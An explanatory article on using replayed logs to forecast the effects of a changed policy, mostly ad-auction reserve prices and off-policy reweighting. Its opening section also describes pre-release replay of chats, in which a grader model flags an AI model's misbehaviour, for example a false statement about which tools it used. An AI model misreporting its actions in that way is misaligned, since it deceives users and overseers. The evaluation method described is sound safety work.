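# Replaying logged traffic to forecast a changed policy, from ad auctions to AI models before release

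## What replay estimates and what a forecast needs

Replay estimates what a change to a computer system would have done. A team records the requests its system handles, runs the changed system on the same requests, and compares the results. Advertising platforms have used replay for more than a decade, mostly to predict how a new pricing rule would alter their revenue. In 2026 OpenAI published a version for language models, which reruns users' past conversations with an unreleased model to forecast how often that model will misbehave.

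A system's *policy* is the rule or model that decides what the system does with each request, such as a pricing rule or a language model. The *log* records the requests, what the old policy did with them, and what followed.

*Real-Time Bidding Benchmarking with iPinYou Dataset* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2014) describes records released by iPinYou, a Chinese company that buys ad space for advertisers. Its sample record concerns a slot of 300 by 250 pixels, auctioned just after midnight on 18 February 2013 with a minimum price of 0. iPinYou bid 753 and paid 15, the highest competing bid. (These are prices per thousand views, in the dataset's own units.) If the auction is replayed with a minimum of 50, the slot still sells to iPinYou, but for 50 instead of 15. With a minimum of 800, the slot goes unsold and the seller earns nothing. Repeating this calculation over millions of records gives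 an estimate of the seller's revenue under a new minimum without charging anyone a different price.

Suppose that in a recorded chat, a user asks an assistant to work out the interest on a loan, and the assistant answers. To replay the chat, a developer deletes the answer and everything after it, and keeps the *prefix*, which is the conversation up to and including the user's message. The new model then writes its own answer. A second model, the *grader*, checks that answer for one kind of misbehaviour, such as a false statement about which tools the assistant used, and flags the answer if it finds any. One result is little evidence of how often the new model misbehaves, so the developer repeats the process over a large sample of chats. The share of answers that the grader flags is the *misbehaviour rate*, usually given per 100,000.

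### Why not simply try the change?

The obvious alternative is an A/B test. The operator splits users at random into two groups, serves one with the old policy and the other with the new, and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance can be attributed to the policy.

In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), who worked on ads for Microsoft's search engine Bing, gave three reasons for not relying on live tests while a change is still taking shape. Each test needs a complete implementation of the change, each typically took a couple of months, and all tests must share a limited amount of traffic. Some companies now run live tests in days, but traffic is still limited. Another concern has become more prominent, because a live test exposes real people to any faults in the new version. In *Screen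 Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) note that when customer-service agents at the Brazilian bank Nubank fail in a live experiment, they can erode customers' trust. The problem is worse for developers of language models, because the harm itself may be what they want to measure. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI says its motive is to learn, before anyone uses a model, where it might introduce new risks.

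So teams use data they already hold to answer a different question. Bottou and colleagues distinguish an A/B test, which estimates how the system *will* perform if a new model replaces the old one, from replay, which estimates how it *would have* performed if the new model had been in place when the data came in. The replay question is *counterfactual* because it concerns something that did not happen.

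### Bids, reserves and clicks

A *bid* is the most an advertiser is willing to pay. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, which is why the iPinYou bid of 753 led to a payment of 15. The *reserve price*, or floor, is the lowest price at which the seller will sell the slot.

Search engines sell several positions on a page and generally charge per click. Each winner pays the smallest bid that would have kept its position. *Generalization Analysis for Game-Theoretic Machine Learning* (2014) describes the simplest version, in which an advertiser whose ad is clicked pays the next-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever is larger. Real systems also weigh how likely each ad is to be clicked, so a low bid on a popular ad can beat a high bid on an unpopular one.

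Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)* has an example with five ads. Google gives each ad a score, the Ad Rank, which combines the bid with the quality of the ad and the context of the search. In the example, the ads score 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5. An ad needs at least 40 to appear above the search results and at least 8 to appear below them. The advertiser whose ad scores 80 pays just enough to beat 50, and the one with 50 pays just enough to beat the threshold of 40. Below the results, the advertiser with 30 pays just enough to beat 10, and the one with 10 pays just enough to beat the threshold of 8. The ad that scores 5 does not appear.

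Suppose Google raised the upper threshold to 60. The ad with 80 would stay where it is and pay enough to clear 60, and the ad with 50 would drop below the results. We can calculate these changes, but not the effect on revenue. Revenue is price times clicks, ads at the top usually get more clicks, and the log doesn't record whether this user would have clicked on the ad with 50 further down the page.

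More generally, Bottou and colleagues say that replay gives a sound answer when the analyst knows every step by which the change affects what is measured. Someone testing a new image classifier on stored, labelled pictures meets this condition because they have both the classifier and the scoring rule. The engineers of an ad system know how it picks ads and sets prices because they built it, but they don't know what makes a person click.

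### Three quantities with similar names

In *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence*, Shekhar and Howard (2026) distinguish three quantities and regard confusing them as the main risk in this kind of work.

The *static replay value* is the average result of applying the new policy to the logged requests with the bidders and their bids unchanged. For an increase in the floor, it can be calculated exactly. Let b be the winning bid in a logged auction, p the price paid and f the new floor. The replayed revenue of that auction is the larger of p and f if b is at least f, and zero otherwise. The static replay value is the average of this revenue over all logged auctions, with unsold slots counted as zero.

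The *off-policy value* is the average outcome that the new policy would have produced on the same stream of requests, estimated from outcomes that really occurred. It needs a log in which the old policy made some of its choices at random. Write e for the *propensity*, the probability with which the old policy took the action it took, and π for the probability that the new policy would take that same action. With y for the recorded outcome, the estimate is

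average of y × (π / e) over the log.

Suppose a platform chose between two price floors by coin toss and earned 10 per auction with one and 14 with the other. A policy that chose the second floor four times in five would have earned about 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 14 = 13.2. This estimate requires known propensities and *support*, meaning that the old policy sometimes took each action the new one would take. If the platform never tried a third floor, the analyst can't use reweighting to find out what that floor would have earned. When both requirements are met, the analyst doesn't have to know why people click, because the log contains real clicks.

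The *live effect* is the change when the new policy serves real traffic, compared with what the old policy would have done over the same period. The other two quantities are levels, so one has to subtract the old policy's value from either before comparing it with the live effect. The live effect includes everything people do in response, such as advertisers revising their bids or running out of money, and users growing tired of the ads or coming back more often. It also depends on how long one waits. Bottou and colleagues point out that a single page adds only a little to anyone's satisfaction, and that the accumulated effect becomes measurable after some weeks. Even an A/B test can miss part of the live effect. An operator can assign users to two groups but probably cannot cleanly assign advertisers at the same time, because several advertisers meet in each auction.

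The off-policy value has little practical use for chats, because two models almost never write the same long answer word for word, which leaves almost nothing to reweight. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's full paper on the method, instead has the new model write a fresh answer. This gives a static replay value. The user's side of the conversation stays fixed, so the rate describes answers to messages that people wrote to a different model.

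### From "would have" to "will"

A static replay value describes the past, so a team that uses it to forecast what will happen after release has to accept five premises.

1. The replay reproduces the system. This fails when the rerun lacks something the live system has, such as a web search that returns today's pages instead of the ones available when the chat took place.
2. The log contains the outcomes that matter, or enough information to predict them reliably. This fails when the new policy puts an ad where the old one never put it, and nobody knows whether the user would have clicked.
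3. People and other systems behave as they did in the log. This fails when higher floors use up advertisers' budgets early, so that they bid less in later auctions.
4. Traffic after release resembles the logged traffic. This fails when a more capable model, a new tool or a world event leads people to ask for different things.
5. The measure captures what matters. This fails when revenue rises because the page carries more ads than users will put up with, and the loss arrives only once they have left.

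The first two premises concern whether the counterfactual answer is right. A replay could satisfy both and still forecast badly, because the third and fourth concern a future that the log does not contain. A forecast can also be accurate about a number that nobody should have been maximising. Bottou and colleagues use the term "isolation assumption" for the assumption that one page's outcome does not affect the others, and say it holds only up to a point. Their remedy is to measure more than revenue, for instance the relevance of the ads as judged by people. Many teams do something similar with a *constraint metric*, a quantity, such as the number of ads per page or the share of slots sold, that must stay within a limit while another improves.

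In a simple auction, the bids determine the price, so the system is easy to reproduce. Predicting how bidders will react to a changed policy is harder, since they have money at stake and good reason to adjust their bids. A chat system is harder to reproduce because its answers may depend on files and web pages that have changed since the traffic was logged. But if the forecast is about whether answers contain forbidden content, the regenerated text is enough to measure that, without predicting user behavior such as clicks.

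### Shadow running and synthetic simulation

Two other methods, sometimes also called replay, let a team study a change without showing it to users. In *shadow running*, the new system receives a copy of live requests as they arrive. In the setup that Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* describes, engineers collect the new system's responses for comparison, and users see only the old system's responses.

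Shadow running is very good at showing whether a system holds up under load. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) reports a week-long shadow run of a new model for Roblox's game search. No requests failed, and 99% of responses came back in under 400 milliseconds. Learning whether players liked the results still required an A/B test, which gave the old and new versions 10% of traffic each for four days. In that test, one component of the model raised the number of qualifying plays per user by 0.34%.

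Shadow running uses current requests in the real environment, which helps with the first and fourth premises but not the second, because users cannot click on a result that never appeared. *PEAR* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that can matter. It describes a system that tunes an online shop's search engine in up to four stages: replay of historical requests, shadow running, a short live test and a longer one. In the replay and shadow stages, a model scores each list of results by predicting the orders it would bring. Two candidates raised that score by 46% and 62% in shadow running. Their observed orders rose by 15% and 30% in the short live test, and in the longer one the main measure, orders per daily active user, rose by 2.7% and 2.2%. The stages use different measures and conditions, so the sizes are not strictly comparable, but the candidate with the higher shadow score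 did worse in the longer test. In a second task, candidates from the first two rounds of search passed the shadow stage but produced no significant gain live. Restrictions on data access kept replay out of these experiments, but the same problem applies to it, since replay in this system relies on the same scoring model and uses older requests.

Shadow running was still useful for screening. Across the three tasks, it narrowed 454 experimental groups to 13 candidates, which spared the shop many live tests.

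*Synthetic simulation* uses recorded requests only as a guide, or not at all. At Nubank, one language model plays a customer while software generates the results of the agent's tool calls. The simulated customer responds to what the agent has just said, so the conversation can differ from recorded ones, whereas a logged user's next message was a reply to the old model. Alcobaça and colleagues ran more than 16,000 such conversations to choose a replacement model, then tested it in a live A/B test, where the share of customers who finished without asking for a human rose by 8.82 percentage points.

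The weakness is that the people are simulated. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) tested language models as stand-ins for human participants, using an archive of past experiments from the website Upworthy. The models' raw answers recovered only 39% of the effect measured in people, but calibrating those answers closed the gap.

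## Recalculating recorded auctions under a new reserve price

For a rule that raises reserve prices, the static replay value takes one line of arithmetic per record. Let b again be the winning bid, p the price paid and f the new reserve, and let D be 1 for a slot that sold and 0 for one that did not, so that unsold slots stay unsold. Shekhar and Howard calculate the value of a pricing rule as the

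average of D × [1 if b ≥ f, otherwise 0] × max(p, f) over all records.

The rule's *lift* is the percentage by which this average exceeds the revenue in the log. A companion paper, *Support-aware offline policy selection for advertising marketplaces* (Shekhar and Howard, 2026), adds that the formula holds fixed how bidders spread their budgets over time, as well as who the bidders are and what they bid.

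### Why the reserve can only go up

The rules in both papers may raise a reserve or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. Suppose a slot had a reserve of 60 and drew bids of 150 and 40, so the buyer paid 60. With a reserve of 30, the buyer would have paid 40. The log records the 150 and the 60 but not the 40, so the formula would take the larger of 60 and 30 and wrongly return 60. Unsold slots are a bigger problem. Some might have sold at a lower reserve, but the log doesn't show at what price. Raising the reserve avoids both problems because it can only cancel a recorded sale, raise its price or leave it unchanged.

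*Real-Time Optimization Of Web Publisher RTB Revenues* (2020) makes the same distinction for sellers. A seller that has seen the top bid can directly calculate revenue at any reserve above the one it used. When every bid fell below the reserve, the seller has to estimate the distribution of the top two bids and calculate expected revenue from it. Sellers can therefore use the direct calculation to find reasons to raise a reserve, but not to detect that their reserves are already too high.

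### Three sales

In an example with three sold slots, each has a reserve of 20. One new rule raises the reserve to 100 for all three. Another raises it to 100 only where the bid exceeds the old reserve by at least 100, so only for bids of 120 or more.

| Winning bid | Paid in the log | Reserve of 100 for all | Reserve of 100 only if the bid is at least 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
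| 150 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 90 | 70 | no sale | 70 |
| **Total** | **210** | **200** | **270** |

The flat increase gains 60 on the first two slots but loses 70 on the third. The conditional rule also gains 60 on the first two, and it keeps the third sale because it doesn't raise the reserve when the bid is only slightly above it. On these numbers, the conditional rule looks like the better one.

### Eighteen rules on 53 million records

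Shekhar and Howard applied the formula to iPinYou's records for 6 to 12 June 2013. The log has 53,289,330 bid opportunities, of which 12,190,344 (22.9%) count as sales. They compared 18 rules with the reserves actually in force:

- Five rules raise every reserve by a percentage, from 5% to 30%.
- Three add a fixed 5, 10 or 20 to every reserve.
- Five lift low reserves to a chosen percentile of the positive reserves in the log. Two of these also lift reserves of zero.
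- Five act only where the bid exceeds the old reserve by some margin, like the conditional rule above.

The winning rule, from the last group, raises the reserve to the 75th percentile when the bid is at least 100 above the old reserve. It gained 47.7% in replay. The runner-up raises every positive reserve to the same percentile, regardless of the bid, and gained 35.5%.

The rules, including the percentiles computed in June, were then frozen and replayed on 10,566,743 opportunities from October. The winner came first again with a lift of 43.9%, and its daily lift ranged from 40.0% to 61.2% over the nine days. The runner-up gained 30.0%. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the ranking. In the companion paper, the same rule won in all 1,000 resamplings of the June data, and its lift had a lower confidence limit of 40.7% after a correction for the number of rules compared.

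A rule can raise revenue and still do damage, so the study also applied seven screens to each rule. Two are the minimum gain and the check on daily gains, and the other five are constraint metrics, which set what the rule must keep. A conversion is a purchase or other action that the advertiser wants. The last column, which is not from the study, shows the calculated result of each screen for a rule that loses no sales.

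| Screen | Needed to pass | Result if the rule loses no sales |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue gain | at least 0.5% | depends on the rule |
| Sales kept over the week | at least 98% | 100% |
| Sales kept on the worst day | at least 98% | 100% |
| Clicks kept | at least 97% | 100% |
| Conversions kept | at least 90% | 100% |
| Clicks plus ten times conversions, kept | at least 97% | 100% |
| Days with a revenue gain | every day | every day on which the rule raises a payment |

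Sixteen of the 18 rules passed every screen. The other two, which raise reserves only to the 25th percentile, failed only because their gains of about 0.2% each were too small. No rule failed a screen meant to protect sales, clicks or conversions. The rules may all have been mild, or almost any rule might have passed those screens on this log. To find out, we have to check whose bids the log contains.

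### One buyer's bids

Shekhar and Howard describe b as the observed bid "or winning-bid proxy", and in the companion paper as the highest logged bid. Zhang and colleagues, who describe the dataset, define the bidding price in each record as iPinYou's own bid. When iPinYou lost, the log has no price and no click. Zhang and colleagues also count bids by advertiser, and the June bids for the five advertisers active that month total exactly 53,289,330. The study's log is therefore every recorded bid that one buying company placed for five clients in one week. *Scalable Bid Landscape Forecasting in Real-time Bidding* (Ghosh, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) uses a June log of the same size and treats it as one buyer's partial view of the market.

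That buyer also bid in an unusual way. *Bid Optimization using Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states that iPinYou bid a fixed 300 for every slot that came up. The bid of 753 in the earlier sample record dates from February. The paper covers three of the five June advertisers, who account for 61% of the study's records, so bids for the other two may have differed somewhat. The average payment in the study's log was about 78, so iPinYou typically bid over 200 more than it paid.

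### Could the retention screens have failed?

A replayed sale disappears only if the new reserve exceeds the bid. At a fixed bid of 300, raising the reserve by 30% cancels a sale only if the old reserve was above about 231, and adding 20 cancels one only if it was above 280. Lifting low reserves to a percentile cancels nothing unless that percentile is above 300. A rule would have to lose about 244,000 sales to fail the weekly retention screen.

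In the companion paper, Shekhar and Howard found few records whose bid was close to the new reserve. Under the median rule, only 225 of the 53 million records had a bid within 1 price unit of the reserve, and 6,757 were within 10. Within 200 units there were 20.8 million, as one would expect if the bids were far above most reserves. The October replay has the same pattern, with 10 of the 18 rules keeping 100.00% of sales, to two decimals, and the worst, the 30% increase, keeping 99.40%.

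If a rule in this set loses no sales, it also keeps every click and conversion, because those belong to the slots that sold. Its revenue can't fall on any day, since no rule in the set ever lowers a payment. Passing six of the seven screens therefore reflects the single fact that the rule lost no sales. The same is true of a check in the companion paper, which found no harm in 44 groups of records, by advertiser, exchange and region. The check defined harm as lower revenue for the seller, which a rule that keeps every sale and lowers no payment can't cause. An extension of the check to 58 groups gave a smallest lower limit of exactly zero, in groups where the rule had changed nothing.

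The weakness is clearer with a more extreme rule, such as a reserve of 200 on every slot that had a lower one. With every bid at 300, replay would show no lost sales and a rise in the average payment from 78 to at least 200. That gain of more than 150% is over three times the winner's, and the rule would pass all seven screens. But a buyer probably would not keep bidding 300 after its costs had more than doubled.

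None of the screens measures what advertisers pay. At the prices in the June log, iPinYou's clients paid an average of about 1.09 yuan per click. Under the winning rule, the same clicks on the same slots would cost about 1.61 yuan each. The screen that combines clicks and conversions is supposed to protect value to advertisers, but it counts only what they receive.

This weakness comes more from the log than from the idea of screening. In the three-sale example, where the bids differ, a retention screen works well. The flat reserve of 100 fails it because it loses a third of the sales. The screens need a log with a fair number of bids close to the reserves under consideration.

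### A price that depends on the bid

The winning rule uses the bid to set the reserve. This is meant to avoid losing sales when the bid is only slightly above the old reserve, as with the bid of 90 in the example. In the iPinYou replay, checking the bid made almost no difference. Raising all low reserves to the median gained 10.1% in June and 12.3% in October, and raising them only where the bid was at least 50 above the old reserve gained the same percentages. Adding 20 to every reserve gained 9.7% in June, and adding 20 only where the bid left a margin of 100 gained 9.8%.

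The fixed bid explains this. If b is always 300, the bid exceeds the old reserve by at least 100 exactly when the old reserve was 200 or less. The winning rule probably beat the runner-up because it also raises reserves of zero, which the runner-up leaves unchanged. Ghosh and colleagues note that sellers often set no reserve. A rule that raised every low reserve to the 75th percentile, whatever the bid, would have tested this directly, but it was not among the 18.

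Zhang and colleagues list the reserve among the details that an exchange sends to a buyer before the buyer bids. In a live auction, an exchange couldn't do this if the reserve depended on the bid, so it would have to keep the reserve secret until the bids were in.

The conditional rule would also change buyers' incentives. In a second-price auction, the winner's own bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. Ghosh and colleagues explain that a buyer who wants a single slot therefore does best to bid what the slot is worth to it, although a limited budget can change that. Under the conditional rule, the buyer who bid 300 in the example pays 100. If it had bid 119, just under the margin, it would have won the same slot for 80. Buyers who noticed this would have a reason to lower their bids, but the replay holds bids fixed.

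With every bid at 300, a rule that raised each reserve of 200 or less to the 75th percentile would get exactly the same replayed lift as the winning rule, without using the bid. A seller could announce that reserve in advance, and buyers would gain nothing by bidding 119 instead of 300. The winning rule does reward buyers for bidding low, but the replayed lift doesn't reflect this. Among the 18 rules, the best one that doesn't use the bid is the runner-up, at 35.5% in June and 30.0% in October.

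### Whose revenue rose by 47.7%?

The payments in the log are iPinYou's purchases, so the revenue in Shekhar and Howard's study is one buyer's cost. Zhang and colleagues list what each advertiser spent, and the June figures for the five clients add up to within about half a percent of the study's baseline revenue. The lift, which Shekhar and Howard present as a gain in the platform's yield (its revenue per opportunity), therefore means that sellers could have charged iPinYou 47.7% more for the slots it won, provided it kept bidding the same amounts.

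A seller's revenue also includes what other bidders pay, but the study values the 41.1 million opportunities that iPinYou did not win at zero. Some of those slots may have gone unsold, but others went to rivals. In a second-price auction, a rival who beat iPinYou's bid of 300 paid at least 300. The new reserve was no higher than 300, so it would not have raised what those rivals paid.

Revenue from one buyer can rise by a much larger percentage than the seller's total revenue, as a rough calculation from the study's totals shows. In the log's units, iPinYou paid about 0.95 billion in June, and the winning rule would have added about 0.46 billion. If rivals bought all the slots that iPinYou lost, at 300 or more each, they paid at least 12.3 billion, and the added 0.46 billion would raise the sellers' revenue from these auctions by at most 3.4%. If rivals bought only half of those slots, the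 limit would be 6.4%. Both limits assume that iPinYou bid 300 throughout, and the log doesn't show how many of the lost slots sold.

Zhang and colleagues mention that iPinYou applied "a linear scale normalisation" to the reserve prices before releasing the data, but they don't give the factor. The replay formula compares reserves directly with bids and payments, so all three must be on the same scale. If the normalisation changed the reserves relative to the payments, the size of every lift in the study is wrong, including the October ones.

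An exchange replaying its own auctions would have neither problem. Its records include the real reserves and every buyer's bids, so it could look up what the other 41 million slots sold for.

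## Bias from the old policy's choices, and correcting it by reweighting

Even if an exchange kept every bid, it would have click data only for the ads its old policy showed, and ad systems usually pick ads because they expect people to click them. Comparing click rates in such a log can therefore give a wrong estimate of a change's effect.

### A comparison that reverses

Bottou and colleagues wanted to know whether Bing's model should consider the strength of the top ad on a page when predicting clicks on the second. They compared 2,000 pages on which the model gave the top ad less than a 15% chance of a click with 2,000 on which it gave the top ad 15% or more. Users clicked on the second ad on 6.2% of the pages with a weak top ad and 7.5% of the pages with a strong one, so a strong top ad seems to help the ad below it.

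They then split each group by the model's prediction for the second ad itself, and the comparison reversed.

| Predicted click rate of the second ad | Clicks on it under a weak top ad | Clicks on it under a strong top ad |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.1% of 1,823 pages | 4.8% of 1,500 pages |
| High | 18.1% of 176 pages | 15.6% of 500 pages |
| **All pages** | **6.2%** | **7.5%** |

In both rows, the second ad does slightly worse under a strong top ad. It does better overall only because the pages with a strong top ad include far more promising second ads (500 against 176). The user's intention is probably a *confounder*, a variable that affects both the thing being compared and the outcome. Someone looking for something to buy is more likely to click on any ad, so these searches have both strong top ads and more clicks on the second ad.

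The click counts are so small that chance could account for any of the differences in the table, including the overall one. The table is therefore better as an illustration of confounding than as evidence about how ads affect each other. Splitting the data also corrects only for recorded confounders, and Bottou and colleagues warn that an unknown one could reverse the result again.

### Deriving the weights

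Choosing ads at random removes the problem, because the user's intention can't affect a random draw. The odds can differ between ads and can depend on anything the system knows about the request, as long as the log records the odds.

Take all requests of one kind, such as the same search by similar users. Let m(A) and m(B) be the average number of clicks that ads A and B would get on these requests. If the new policy shows the ads with probabilities π(A) and π(B), its value is

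π(A) × m(A) + π(B) × m(B).

The old policy showed them with propensities e(A) and e(B), so the average in the log is about

e(A) × m(A) + e(B) × m(B).

Now multiply the clicks in each record by π/e for the ad that appeared. The average becomes

e(A) × [π(A) / e(A)] × m(A) + e(B) × [π(B) / e(B)] × m(B).

The propensities cancel and leave the value of the new policy. Repeating this for every kind of request gives the off-policy value as the average of y × (π / e) over the log. Statisticians call this *inverse propensity weighting* because a record counts for more if the old policy was unlikely to make the choice it records.

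The derivation depends on three conditions. The propensities in the weights must be the true ones, or they don't cancel. The old policy needs support, because dividing by a propensity of zero is impossible. And the records that show A must have the same average outcome, m(A), that A would have had on all requests of that kind. A hidden common cause breaks this last condition, for instance if staff switch to ad A by hand whenever sales are strong, without this being logged. When all three conditions hold, the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it would be right on average over many such logs, though the estimate from a single log can still be far off.

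### How much a hundred records can show

Suppose the old policy drew ads at random, with propensities of 0.9 for ad A and 0.1 for ad B, and showed A 900 times and B 100 times. Users clicked on B 8 times. For a new policy that always shows B, each record of A has a weight of 0 / 0.9 = 0, and each record of B has a weight of 1 / 0.1 = 10. The estimate is 8 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.08 clicks per page.

The log has 1,000 records, but the 900 that show A contribute nothing. The effective sample size measures this:

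(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 1,000² / 10,000 = 100.

With 100 records, the 95% margin of error is about 0.05, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.03 to 0.13. A smaller change is easier to evaluate. If the new policy shows each ad half the time, the weights are 0.56 and 5, and the effective sample size is 360.

The weights in this example average exactly 1, as they should. If B had happened to come up 120 times and received 10 clicks, they would average 1.2, and the estimate would be 0.10 even though only 8.3% of the people who saw B clicked on it. Dividing the estimate by the average weight corrects this and gives the *self-normalised* estimate, which is slightly biased but more stable. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Counterfactual Methods in Dynamic Auction Environments* (Guha and Pathak, 2025) describes this trade-off and several alternatives.

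The average weight should be close to 1, so a value far from 1 is also a useful warning sign. In *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) released over 100 million records of banner ads from the advertising company Criteo, whose system had drawn the products in each banner at random with recorded propensities. They then used the records to evaluate a policy that picks products with equal probability. The average weight was 0.98 for banners with one product but 0.37 for banners with five, where its 99% confidence interval didn't include 1.

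The old policy had support because it gave every possible banner some chance of appearing. But many banners had such a small chance that too few of them appeared in the log, and the missing records would have had enormous weights. For five products, the plain estimate was 59 clicks per 10,000 banners and the self-normalised estimate was 157. The old policy had earned 126, so nobody could tell from these estimates whether the new policy was better or worse.

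### Keeping only the records that match

In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) describe a simple special case, which they also call replay. They worked on the Yahoo front page, where an algorithm chose one news story to feature for each visitor. For each visit in a log of randomly chosen stories, the analyst checks which story the new policy would have featured. The analyst keeps the record if that is the story the visitor saw and discards it otherwise. The estimate is the click rate among the remaining records.

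If the old policy chose among K stories with equal probability, each matching record has a weight of K and every other record has a weight of 0. The click rate among the matches is therefore the self-normalised estimate. About one record in K matches, so with 20 stories the analyst discards about 95% of the log. The method also works if the old policy chose randomly with unequal probabilities, but it then discards even more records.

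Rerunning an auction means recalculating the price in every record, which requires a known pricing rule but no randomness. The matching method works without recalculation, but only if the old policy made its choices at random.

Li and colleagues tested the method over ten days in November 2009. One group of visitors saw random stories from a pool of about 20, which gave about 40 million records. A second group saw the story that an existing algorithm rated highest at the time. The team used the random log to estimate this algorithm's click rate, and the estimate was very close to the real rate on each day. People in the second group often saw the same story several times, which probably made them less likely to click, so the team had to count consecutive views of a story by one person as a single visit.

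They also compared algorithms that kept learning from clicks. In this comparison, unrecorded business rules, such as forcing a story to appear at a certain time, changed the live click rates by a factor that varied from day to day. The factor was similar for each algorithm, so the method was better at comparing algorithms than at predicting the click rate on a given day.

For learning algorithms, the claim that the method is unbiased also assumes that the world stays the same throughout the log, but a news story lasts from a few hours to two days and loses clicks as it ages. If an algorithm sees only one visit in 20, it has a twentieth as many visits to learn from before each story goes stale. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) suggests that this is probably why a fairly simple algorithm won a contest that used the method on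 Yahoo data. A longer log doesn't help, because the extra records are about different stories.

### Clipping large weights

When a weight is very large, a single click can dominate the estimate. *Clipping* prevents this by limiting the weights. Bottou and colleagues set any weight above the limit to zero, while other versions reduce it to the limit. Both make the estimate too low on average when outcomes can't be negative. In the example with ads A and B, a limit of 5 would remove every record of B in the first version, giving an estimate of 0, and would halve the estimate to 0.04 in the second.

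Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, get a similar effect by setting a minimum for the propensities. They prove that, if the propensities are otherwise correct, the expected estimate is never above the true value but may be far below it.

Bottou and colleagues also bound the bias from clipping. Suppose the weights average 0.95 after clipping. Then clipping has left out about 5% of what the new policy would do. If each page gets at most one click, the missing part could add between 0 and 0.05 clicks per page. A clipped estimate of 0.06 therefore means a true value between 0.06 and 0.11, before allowing for sampling noise.

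Two separate confidence intervals describe the two kinds of uncertainty. The *outer* interval covers sampling noise in the clipped estimate, and if it is wide, the operator needs more data of the same kind. The *inner* interval covers the part that clipping removed. If it is wide, it is better to change the experiment so that the old policy tries more of what the new policy would do.

### Randomised reserves at Bing

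Bottou and colleagues used these methods to estimate the effect of changing the reserves for ads above Bing's search results. Like the thresholds in Google's example, these reserves determine which ads appear above the results and which move to a less prominent place.

For each page in the experiment, Bing multiplied these reserves by a random number drawn from a log-normal distribution with a mean of 1. About 95% of the numbers were between 0.5 and 1.7. Bing recorded 22 million pages over five weeks, and because the reserves varied randomly, the log contained real clicks on similar ads in both places.

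To estimate the effect of a new average reserve, the team weighted each page by the probability density of its multiplier under the new distribution, divided by its density under the old one. For an 18% cut with the same amount of randomness, a page with a multiplier of 0.8 has a weight of about 1.19, and one with a multiplier of 1.5 has a weight of about 0.30. The team repeated this for many possible changes and, from one experiment, got curves for the number of ads above the results, clicks per page and revenue per page. The same log can also be used to estimate the effects of changes that nobody had in mind when it was collected, such as raising reserves only for certain searches.

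The team checked the curves against a second group of pages of the same size, where Bing had actually cut the reserves by about 18%. The measured results closely matched the estimates for all three quantities. But 18% is well within the range that the random multipliers covered. The formula for effective sample size reduces the 22 million pages to about 14 million for an 18% cut and only about 106,000 for a 50% cut. The inner intervals also widened sharply outside the range the experiment explored. Revenue was harder to estimate than clicks, because prices are high for a few very competitive searches.

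The check doesn't show how advertisers would react to lower reserves. Bing assigned each page to a group at random, so the same advertisers bid in all groups at once and had little chance to respond to one group's reserves.

Randomising did little harm. The randomised pages showed slightly more ads above the results than pages with normal reserves, but clicks and revenue didn't differ significantly. It could do more harm in a system that must sometimes show people something it expects them to dislike. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) analyses how to choose the policy that collects the logs. Concentrating on actions that do well makes estimates less noisy, but it risks leaving out actions that a future policy would take.

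### When no limit on the weights works

The Bing experiment randomised one number per page. A system that chooses and orders several products has far more possible actions, so its weights can be much larger. In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) looked for a suitable limit on the weights in one of Criteo's past A/B tests, where they wanted to detect a 1% difference. Keeping the noise low enough required a limit below 100, but keeping the worst-case bias low enough required a limit above 10²³.

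They then compared clipped estimates, using a limit of 100, with the results of 39 A/B tests. The estimates missed 64% of the real improvements. This is expected because clipping removes value from the actions that the new policy takes much more often than the old one, and a good new policy gets its improvement from those actions.

Self-normalising reduced the share of missed improvements to 33%. It in effect assumes that the clipped part of the traffic performs like the rest, which can be badly wrong. In an example from the paper, registered customers are 10% of traffic, and a new policy raises their average value from 10 to 12 while everyone else stays at 1. The true average rises from 1.9 to 2.1, but if clipping removes 30% of the weight for registered customers and none for the others, the self-normalised estimate is 1.8, so the improvement looks like a loss.

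Gilotte and colleagues therefore made the correction separately for each request, so that heavy clipping for one kind of customer no longer shifts the average towards another. This version missed 16% of the real improvements, but only about 56% of the improvements it predicted were real. They argue that false alarms are better than misses, because a false alarm leads to one unnecessary A/B test, whereas the company may never test an improvement that the estimate missed.

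### An old policy that never randomises

In most ad auctions, the ad with the highest score always wins, so its propensity is 1 and every other ad's is 0. Yeom, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Determinism*, show what happens if one applies the formula anyway. When the new policy also picks a single winner, each record has a weight of 1 if both policies choose the same ad and 0 if they don't. The estimate counts every disagreement as zero clicks, so it can't exceed the old policy's click rate, even if the new policy is better. Self-normalising removes this ceiling, but the estimate then includes only pages where both policies show the same ad, so it can't be used to tell which policy chooses better.

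The old policy has to try each ad on each kind of search, even if every ad already appears often somewhere in the log. *Exploration Scavenging* (Langford, Strehl and Wortman, 2008) proves this with an example that we can put in terms of two searches. Suppose half of users search for flights and always see ad A, which nobody clicks, while the other half search for shoes and always see ad B, which everybody clicks. The new policy would swap the ads. Everyone might click on the swapped ads, or nobody might. The log would be identical in both cases, so no method can determine from it which would happen, even though each ad appears on half of the pages.

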